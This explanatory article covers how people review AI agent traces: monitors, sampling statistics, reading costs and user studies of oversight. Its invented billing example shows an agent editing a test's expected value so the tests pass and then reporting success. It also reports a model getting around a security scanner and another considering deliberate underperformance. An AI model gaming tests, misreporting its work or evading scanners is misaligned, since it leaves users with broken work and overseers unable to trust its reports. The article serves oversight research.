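# Human review of AI agent traces: how much people can read and how to choose which agents to inspect

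## What an agent trace contains and how it is reviewed

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software around the model records what went in, what the model wrote and what the tools returned. This record is a trace, though many sources call it a transcript, a trajectory or a log. AI developers, companies that deploy agents, government testing bodies and academic researchers read traces to learn how an agent behaved. They seldom read everything, since a single trace can be as long as a book, and most of them use software to choose what to read.

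### An example

In this invented trace, a shop's billing program charges some customers one cent too much, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem.

1. The developer instructs the agent to repair the overcharge and to make sure that all 42 of the program's tests pass.
2. The agent runs the tests. The output lists 41 passes and one failure: for three items at $1.06 each with 10% tax, the test expects $3.50 and the program returns $3.51.
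3. The model writes a passage of reasoning: the program rounds the tax on every item, and it should round once for the whole invoice.
4. The agent edits the rounding code, and the tool confirms that it has saved the file.
5. The agent runs the tests again. The same test fails, with the same $3.51.
6. The agent opens the test file and changes the expected total from $3.50 to $3.51.
7. The agent runs the tests a third time, and all 42 pass.
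8. The agent reports to the developer that it has corrected the rounding and that all 42 tests pass.

The program still overcharges, but only step 6 reveals the fault. The developer would not suspect it from the final report, and a scoring script that counted passing tests would give full marks.

Step 6 is a tool call, a request from the model for the surrounding software to carry out an operation. The edit in step 4 and the three test runs are also tool calls, and each call returns a tool output. Step 3 is chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. All eight steps make up one run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task. If the developer started the agent from scratch on the same problem, that would be a second run with its own trace. Trace length is usually measured in tokens, the units of text a language model processes. A token is about three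 quarters of an English word.

Real traces contain more than this. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides them into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs come from the task, the software that runs the agent and the company that supplies the model, so it can take some work to establish what the agent saw, and the verdict can depend on it. If the developer had told the agent that some tests were out of date and needed correcting, step 6 might be a reasonable (though mistaken) edit. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can classify reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, without the full instructions and constraints.

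The agent's reasoning is often missing or unreadable. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs that two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, keep by default. The user's messages, tool calls and tool outputs were in plain text, but the reasoning was encrypted. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects, of which just over 6,600 include reasoning text. A reviewer of the billing trace might therefore have to judge step 6 from the edit alone.

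### Why people read traces

Much of the published work starts from test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its results usually show only whether each run passed. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that passed a bug-fixing task by copying the repair from the project's own version history, so their scores overstated their skill. Scores can also be too low. Transluce, a research group that builds a trace-reading tool named Docent, found that a security benchmark lacked software packages the agent was trying to use. Adding them raised the solve rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 68.6% to 78%. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using similar tools to find and fix cheating in the center's own tests.

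People also read traces to find misbehaviour, regardless of the agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases that include customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount, and a model that considered underperforming on purpose before it gave an honest answer. The second case did not affect the outcome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different difficulty, with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a security scanner blocked one of its attempts, the model found a way around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the full sequence is something no one would have approved.

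In an incident investigation, the reader already knows the harm and works backwards from it. METR, which evaluates AI models, did this in August 2026 for an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face.

These purposes call for different kinds of reading. Someone looking for a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, may need only a few confirmed cases. Kirgis and colleagues advise that such a search should above all avoid misses, because a person can easily weed out false alarms. Someone assessing a claim about a score needs a rate, such as the share of passing runs in which the agent cheated, and can't get it from a few striking examples. An investigator needs the complete record of a few runs, in order, and gaps in the logs may be a bigger problem than a shortage of readers.

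### From recording to decision

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from UK and US government institutes, METR and several other bodies, describes the process most fully. The paper is aimed at research, but a company that monitors its own agents works in much the same order. It records the traces, runs an automated first pass, flags some of them, queues the flagged ones for human review, and decides what to do.

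Dubois and colleagues recommend storing traces in a database that reviewers can filter by model, task, score or error code. In the first pass, reviewers run one or more scanners, which are rules or model prompts that each check every trace for one stated behaviour. For the billing agent, a rule could pick out every run that edits a test file. This would take almost no computing power and would catch step 6, but it would also flag every legitimate update to a test.

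Simple rules miss behaviour that takes many forms. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues searched for runs in which the agent had refused the task, using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but some clear refusals contained none of the words. They then had a language model grade the runs using four written categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, the model sometimes continued the task in the trace instead of grading it, but rewriting the prompt fixed this.

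A monitor is an AI model that reads traces and scores them or flags them for human attention. Dubois and colleagues advise making the monitor cite the passage behind each flag, because models sometimes report content that is not in the trace. The citation also saves reading time, since a reviewer can open the billing trace at step 6 and read a few steps on either side, which they say can be more useful than reading whole traces. Their other shortcut, reading only the start and end of some traces to cover more of them, would miss the problem here because the trace starts with an ordinary request and ends with a clean report.

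When there are more flags than reviewers have time to check, they need triage, which means ranking traces or agents so that people review the most important ones first. A reviewer then confirms or dismisses each flag, and the next step depends on the purpose of the review. An evaluator may drop the run from the score or repair the task. The shop's developer would restore the test and perhaps take away the agent's permission to edit test files.

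### Reviewing afterwards and stopping an action

A scanner can run over stored traces or while the agent is still working. After a run ends, a reviewer can see all of it, including the outcome, and has time to study it, but cannot undo what the agent did. A real-time check can stop an action, such as a change to a file, before it happens. However, it has to judge an unfinished trace quickly, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

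OpenAI built a check of the second kind after the incidents with its long-running model. The monitor reads the trace as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and either ends the work or lets it continue. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. It reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low in severity. It does not give the number of actions caught or missed. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

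Asking a person to approve every action is the strictest real-time check, and it is the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not necessarily approving each step. Real-time attention is worth most for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and these appeared to make up only 0.8% of the paper's sample of nearly a million tool calls. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and could see only part of each customer's system. If it is roughly right, later review can still repair most mistakes, provided it comes soon enough. The edit in step 6 takes seconds to reverse, but the shop keeps sending out wrong invoices until someone finds it.

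### Measuring a monitor

Suppose that a company has 10,000 traces and that 100 of them are truly bad. These counts are invented, like the billing trace.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traces that are truly bad, here 1%. Recall is the share of truly bad traces that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are truly bad, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. A reviewer who works through the flagged traces will therefore find that about six in seven are harmless.

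Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 traces are bad, the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, flags 8 bad traces and about 500 harmless ones, and its precision falls below 2%. The queue shrinks only from 575 traces to about 508, but it contains a tenth as many bad ones. A monitor that performs well on a test set where half the traces are bad can therefore be nearly useless when bad traces are rare.

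Precision is also the easiest of these numbers to check, since reviewers read the flagged traces anyway. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents across benchmarks, validated its automated analysis by manually checking a sample of flagged logs. That procedure cannot measure recall, because the 20 missed traces in the table are among the 9,425 unflagged ones. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to read a sample of unflagged traces too.

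### How long traces have become

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 traces from cybersecurity tasks in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025). Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. The institute ended each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. By March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, it was allowing 50 million, after finding with the security company Irregular that models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In April 2026 it reported runs of up to 100 million tokens on simulated network attacks.

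UK AISI expects the growth to continue, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), it estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. The second figure looks imprecise, because the same page describes a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, under which a forty-hour task should need at most forty times the tokens of a one-hour task. The underlying work has not yet been published.

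These budgets overstate what a person would have to read, because the model re-reads the whole conversation at every step and the software counts that text again each time. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in 4,265 real coding sessions, most of them from 2026. In the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. Across all sessions, re-read text made up about 95% of the tokens processed. A 50-million-token run with the same proportions would contain at most about 2.3 million tokens of new text, which is still about 1.7 million words.

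Most everyday traces are much shorter, and the growth is in the longest ones. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data had 25 tool calls, but one session in a hundred had 1,438 or more. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Code, where the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had arrived. OpenAI describes models that act over hours, days or even weeks.

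A team's review budget, the human hours it has for reading traces in a given period, does not rise to match. The team therefore has to choose which traces to read and which agents to inspect most closely. Flags and samples help it choose traces once the traces exist. The choice of agents also depends on what each agent could damage. An agent that can only propose changes to a billing program may need less review time than one that can send the invoices, even if a monitor flags both equally often.

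## How much a person can read, and what sampling can show

To plan its reviewers' time, a team needs to know how much text a person can read in an hour. From that it can work out how rare a behaviour it could find by reading randomly chosen traces, and how many of a monitor's false alarms it would have time to check.

### Reading speed

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, which is below the commonly quoted 300. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word to a token, the rough rate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, the conversion is:

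- 238 words × 60 minutes = 14,280 words an hour
- 14,280 ÷ 0.75 = about 19,000 tokens an hour
- 1,000,000 tokens ÷ 19,000 = about 53 hours

A million-token trace would take 42 hours to read at 300 words a minute and 71 hours at 175. Reading the 2.3 million tokens of new text in a 50-million-token run would take about 121 hours at the average reading speed, or three working weeks. The median coding session in Zhu and colleagues' data, with 25 tool calls, would take roughly an hour and a half to read if each step added a typical amount of new text.

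Even one agent can write faster than a person can read. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) puts the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 models at about 99 tokens a second. That is about 357,000 tokens an hour, or 19 times the average reading speed. In practice, agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, but the tools' output adds more text to the trace.

The nearest published figure for a reviewer's hourly pay comes from the review of chatbot conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. They reportedly earn over $50 an hour (Tom's Hardware, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*). That figure seems to come from one reviewer in North America, cited in The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок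 пользователей с ChatGPT*. At $50 an hour, reading a million-token trace once costs about $2,600 in wages. The contractors mostly judge the tone and usefulness of chat replies, and someone who can follow an agent through a network attack would probably have to be paid more.

### Skimming, and reading code

The 53-hour estimate could be far too high, because reviewers don't read every word. Su and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research in which expert programmers jumped around the code and looked longer at the line that declares a function than at its contents. Brysbaert cites estimates by the reading researcher Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning for particular words. At those speeds, a million tokens would take 28 hours to skim or 19 to scan. Brysbaert disputes much of Carver's theory of fixed reading speeds, so both figures are rough.

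The estimate could also be too low. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying for facts, which are closer to trace review than ordinary reading is. He also cites an experiment in which people read difficult texts at only 182 words a minute. In another, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes at home, with no difference in comprehension.

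Code takes longer still if the reader is looking for faults. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, analysed work records from 35 industrial software projects. In two of the organisations, developers reviewed their own code and colleagues then inspected it. The last column below shows how long 50,000 lines would take at their speeds, which is a million tokens of code according to Google's *Long context*.

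| Organisation and type of review | Lines per hour | Share of defects found | Hours for 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer's own review | 709 | 14% | 71 |
| A, inspection by colleagues | 214 | 68% | 234 |
| B, developer's own review | 332 | 25% | 150 |
| B, inspection by colleagues | 64 | 65% | 776 |

Google's conversion assumes lines of 80 characters. Most lines of code are shorter, so a million tokens would contain more of them and take longer to read. Speed can't explain the whole difference in defects found, since colleagues may notice things the author overlooks. The 14% also includes defects that an automatic checking tool found.

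*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects older measurements with similar results. In a 1991 study by Russell, inspectors who read 150 lines an hour found errors amounting to 3.7% of the lines, and at 750 lines an hour they found 0.8%. If the code was equally faulty in both cases, the fast readers missed about four-fifths of the errors that slower readers would have caught. But because they read five times as many lines, they found about as many errors per hour (6.0, compared with 5.6 for the slow readers). Skimming may therefore be a good way to collect some examples of cheating, but it is a poor way to show that a particular trace is clean.

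*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives the slowest recommended speed, about one 300-word page an hour for a formal inspection. At that speed, a million-token trace would take 2,500 hours to read. Nobody would read a whole trace this way, but it might suit the few steps around a serious flag.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a share p of all traces contains some behaviour. A trace that a reviewer picks at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n such traces are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the behaviour at least once is therefore

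1 − (1 − p)^n

| True rate of the behaviour | 30 traces | 300 traces | 3,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A reviewer who reads 300 traces will probably see something that happens in 1% of runs but miss something that happens in 0.1%.

Often the reviewer has found nothing and wants to know how common the behaviour could still be. The standard method is to find the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

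- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If a reviewer finds no cases of a problem in n random traces, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher at that confidence, someone has to read about 3,000 random traces and find no cases. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, no more than about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no cases. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, which also depends on what the reviewer knew beforehand.

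If the sample contains one bad trace, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the team would need to read about 4,700 traces, and find no other bad ones, to rule out the same rate.

The total number of traces barely affects the bound on the rate of bad runs, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Three thousand clean traces support the same bound whether the company has 100,000 runs or ten million. But the number of bad runs that could remain grows from up to 100 to up to 10,000, so a company that expands its use of agents and keeps the same sample size accepts more undiscovered harm.

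Reading 3,000 traces of 10,000 words each would take 2,100 hours, at 42 minutes per trace. That is about a year of full-time work and would cost $105,000 at $50 an hour. If each trace had a million tokens, reading them all would take about 158,000 hours. Reading thirty of the 10,000-word traces would take only 21 hours, but if none of them showed a problem, up to 10% of all the traces could still have one.

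### Missed cases and related runs

The rule of three holds only if the reader misses nothing. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of traces and the reader misses 40% of cases, the reader will recognise it in only 0.6p of traces. Finding no cases in n traces then shows that 0.6p is below 3/n, so p is below 5/n. After 3,000 traces with no cases found, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 600. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 5,000 such traces.

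Missing 40% would not be unusual, since the inspections by colleagues in Nichols's data missed about a third of the defects. Readers' attention also drifts. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted people reading difficult texts and asked what they had been thinking about. The readers reported unrelated thoughts for 42% of the sentences, and they did worse on comprehension questions about those sentences. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* recommends limiting code inspection to two hours as a general rule.

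A team can estimate its own miss rate by planting known bad traces among the ones it gives to reviewers. The 5/n correction works only if the reviewer is equally likely to notice every case. If a subtle kind of cheating looks like normal work to the reviewer, or shows only in reasoning that the company cannot see, the team cannot put an upper limit on how often it happens, however many traces the reviewer finds clean.

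The rule also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 300 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and reads all 3,000 traces. If a flaw in a task leads the agent to cheat on every attempt or on none, the other nine attempts add no information, and the bound for new tasks is 3/300, or 1%. The dependence is usually partial. A rough correction is to divide the number of traces, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 traces count as about 1,070 independent ones, and the bound is 0.28% rather than 0.1%.

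A team that wants to know only the rate in its own archive can avoid this problem by drawing traces at random from the whole archive. The result applies to that archive, but it may not hold for the next version of the agent or for the same agent with access to a new tool.

### What false alarms cost

Monitors are attractive because random reading finds so few rare cases. Whether they save time depends mainly on false alarms. Take an invented company with 100,000 runs, 100 of them bad, and two invented monitors:

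| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Bad runs flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 4,995 | 100 |
| Total flags | 5,085 | 160 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 38% |
| Review time at 15 minutes a flag | 1,271 hours | 40 hours |

The sensitive monitor catches 30 more bad runs, but each one takes an extra 41 hours of review to catch. That could be worthwhile if a bad run means a deleted customer database, but not if it means an edited test that someone can restore in seconds.

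If the company has only 40 hours for review, the sensitive monitor is the worse choice even for catching bad runs. Reviewers would read 160 of its 5,085 flagged traces and, taking them in random order, find about three bad runs. With the strict monitor, they would find 60 in the same time. Without any monitor, 160 randomly chosen traces would contain 0.16 bad runs on average, so reviewers would still find about 18 times as many with the sensitive monitor as with random sampling.

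Many monitors produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the two columns could describe one monitor at two different thresholds. The company can then choose a threshold that fits its review time. At 15 minutes a flag, 40 hours is enough to review 160 flags, so the company can set the threshold to produce about that many, or just read the 160 highest-scoring traces.

With a base rate b, a recall r and a false-positive rate f, precision is

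rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

Half of a monitor's flags are correct when rb = f(1 − b), where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recall of 90%, f is about 0.09%, or one false alarm in every 1,100 harmless traces. A test on a few hundred harmless traces cannot show that a monitor's false-positive rate is this low. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless traces with no false alarms.

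The 15 minutes are also an assumption. At the average reading speed, a reviewer can read about 4,800 tokens in that time, which is about half a percent of a million-token trace. The estimate holds only if the monitor points to the right passage and the reviewer can judge it without reading much else.

The strict monitor also leaves 40 bad runs among the 99,840 it does not flag. Dubois and colleagues' advice to read some unflagged traces is sound, but a small sample won't reveal much here. A sample of 300 unflagged traces has about an 11% chance of including any of the 40. If all 300 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the share of unflagged runs that are bad, which is still almost 1,000 runs. As far as the company could tell, its monitor's recall might be anywhere above 6%.

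### Estimating a rate from an unequal sample

A team that chooses traces by following a monitor's flags reads an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the company reads all 160 runs flagged by the strict monitor and finds the 60 bad ones, then reads 1,000 unflagged runs at random and finds one more. In total, 61 of the 1,160 traces it read were bad, or 5.3%. The true rate is 0.1%. The reviewers' figure is much higher because they read every flagged run but only about one in 100 of the others.

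Weighting each sampled run by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the estimate. Flagged runs were certain to be sampled, so each counts once, while each unflagged run had about a 1 in 100 chance and so counts as about 100. The estimate becomes 60 + 100 = 160 bad runs, or 0.16%.

That is much closer to the true 100, but it is still unreliable. The estimate would have been 60 if the 1,000 unflagged runs had contained no bad ones, and about 260 if they had contained two. Over many repeats the estimates average 100, but each one depends heavily on one or two traces with large weights. The company could reduce this variation by reading more unflagged runs. If its monitor gives scores, the company could also read more of the runs just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably more common, and give those runs smaller weights.

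Weighting works only if every trace had a known, non-zero chance of being selected. A trace that a reviewer opened on a hunch had no known chance, so it can't be weighted afterwards. A team that wants both to find leads and to estimate a rate therefore has to keep part of its review budget for random draws, even though most of those traces will be dull. It can still include targeted runs in the estimate, such as those with a customer complaint, if it treats them as a separate group and reads all of them.

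### Correcting a monitor's count with a few human labels

When a behaviour is fairly common, a team can use prediction-powered inference to make better use of the monitor's verdicts on traces that nobody has read. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for any setting with a few hard-to-obtain measurements and many easily obtained machine predictions, and demonstrated it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions, and they narrow as the predictions become more accurate.

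In its simplest form, the method takes the monitor's rate on the unread traces and adds the average difference between human and monitor judgments on a random sample that people have read. In an invented example, a team has 10,000 traces and wants to know how often a coding agent edits a test to make it pass.

1. The monitor checks all 10,000 traces. People read a random 500.
2. On the other 9,500, the monitor flags 12%.
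3. On the 500, the monitor flags 50. The readers reject 5 of those flags and find 3 cases that the monitor missed, which makes 48 real cases.
4. The monitor's count on the 500 is too high by 2, or 0.4% of the sample.
5. The corrected estimate is 12% − 0.4% = 11.6%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 48 out of 500, or 9.6%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.3 points, and people would have had to read about 2,000 traces to match that without the monitor. The corrected estimate is higher because the 500 traces happened to include a smaller share of flagged runs than the other 9,500, and using the monitor's verdicts on those 9,500 corrects for the difference.

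A poor monitor can make things worse in this simple form. If the readers had rejected 25 of the 50 flags, the corrected estimate would have been slightly less precise than the human labels on their own. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, with a factor λ that sets how much the monitor's verdicts count:

estimate = λ × (monitor's rate on the unread traces) + average of (human verdict − λ × monitor verdict) on the traces people read

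Verdicts are 1 for a bad trace and 0 for a harmless one. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 removes the monitor's verdicts from the estimate. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the monitor is biased, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

The method is much less useful for rare behaviour. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 500 will probably contain one case or none, so the readers will hardly ever see what the monitor misses. The team would have to oversample suspicious traces and apply the inverse weights to the correction as well. The labelled sample also has to include unflagged traces, or the correction won't account for bad runs the monitor missed.

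The correction also assumes that the human verdicts are right. If readers miss a third of the edited tests, the estimate will be about a third too low no matter how many traces the monitor checks, and the narrow margin of error will not reflect this.

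## Studies of people reading traces

Most teams don't know how often their reviewers miss errors, but a few experiments from 2026 give a rough idea. In the experiments that counted errors, people missed about 45% to 60% of them. Most participants checked a single answer or a short program, which is far less to read than a long trace.

### Checking a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

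In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. They could change its plan, take over the browser or try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
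| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residency affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong, so a plausible estimate would give them no reason to open it.

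Only one pizza order was wrong. The participant had asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, and read in the log that all three had been added to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two items. Even someone who read every line of the log could have missed the error, because finding it required comparing the log with the browser.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tested shorter displays. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. They looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as right for some tasks. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

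- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots
- a checklist of the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written justification | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
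| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the checklist's lead. The times include thinking aloud and filling in a form. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement, but a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong number. Looking at the process did help some participants. One rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether the author of a review had children.

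For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Standard display | New display |
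|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display than with the standard one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from right answers, because participants rejected two of these with the standard display and none with the new one. The new display therefore saved people some time when they caught an error, but it did not help them catch more errors.

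The change in confidence could do more harm. With the standard display, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a team could have used confidence to decide which verdicts needed a second reader. With the new display, that difference disappeared. People wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

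The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even if it was not. An automatic summary of a trace could easily have the same weakness. A checklist based on independent evidence might work better, but these studies did not test one.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people who used four strategies to supervise agents as they worked on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how often participants faced a problematic action than whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping those that remained. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment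 looked like it needed a decision.

### Checking code that looks finished

Code is easier to test than an answer from the web, but people miss errors in it too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

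In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers went through the records of each task to find where the checking had stopped:

| What the participant did | Errors missed |
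|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but for nothing in particular | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the misses, the participant never looked for anything specific. Many reran an existing example or just asked the agent to check its code. They were active throughout, so a log of their clicks would have made the review look more thorough than it was. On tasks where participants fixed the error, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

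After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but were better at choosing what to check. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant began to expect traps in the tasks.

The results also depended heavily on the error and the reader. Participants fixed 8% of the errors in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A miss rate measured on one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence about the miss rate on another, and a person who uses agents every day is not necessarily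 a good reviewer.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) describes four engineers using a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers worked hard on the plan, but two looked around the room while the agent was writing code, and another made the remark in the title. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. This is weak evidence of poor checking, because the study had only four people and a simple task, and an engineer who has confirmed that the spreadsheet is right may have no reason to count functions.

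In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu report interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its work afterwards, they used four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
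- They skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

With most of these shortcuts, a reviewer would miss the edited test in the billing trace, because the agent's diagnosis was sensible and all the tests passed. A reviewer who skimmed the list of changed files might see that the agent had edited a test, but would still have to ask why.

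The shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and some used them for prototypes that did not need careful checking. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. This can take more than one reading, because the agent may change other parts of the code when it fixes a problem, and the developer then has to review all of it again.

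### Reading only the agent's report

Many developers learn what an agent did mainly from the message it writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 sessions from the SWE-chat collection. Half the sessions had 59 or more actions, while the typical final message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about 9% of its session's actions.

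A summary has to leave out most details, so that figure alone is not alarming. But a report's completeness was almost no help in spotting trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions. A reviewer therefore can't safely skip a trace just because the report is detailed.

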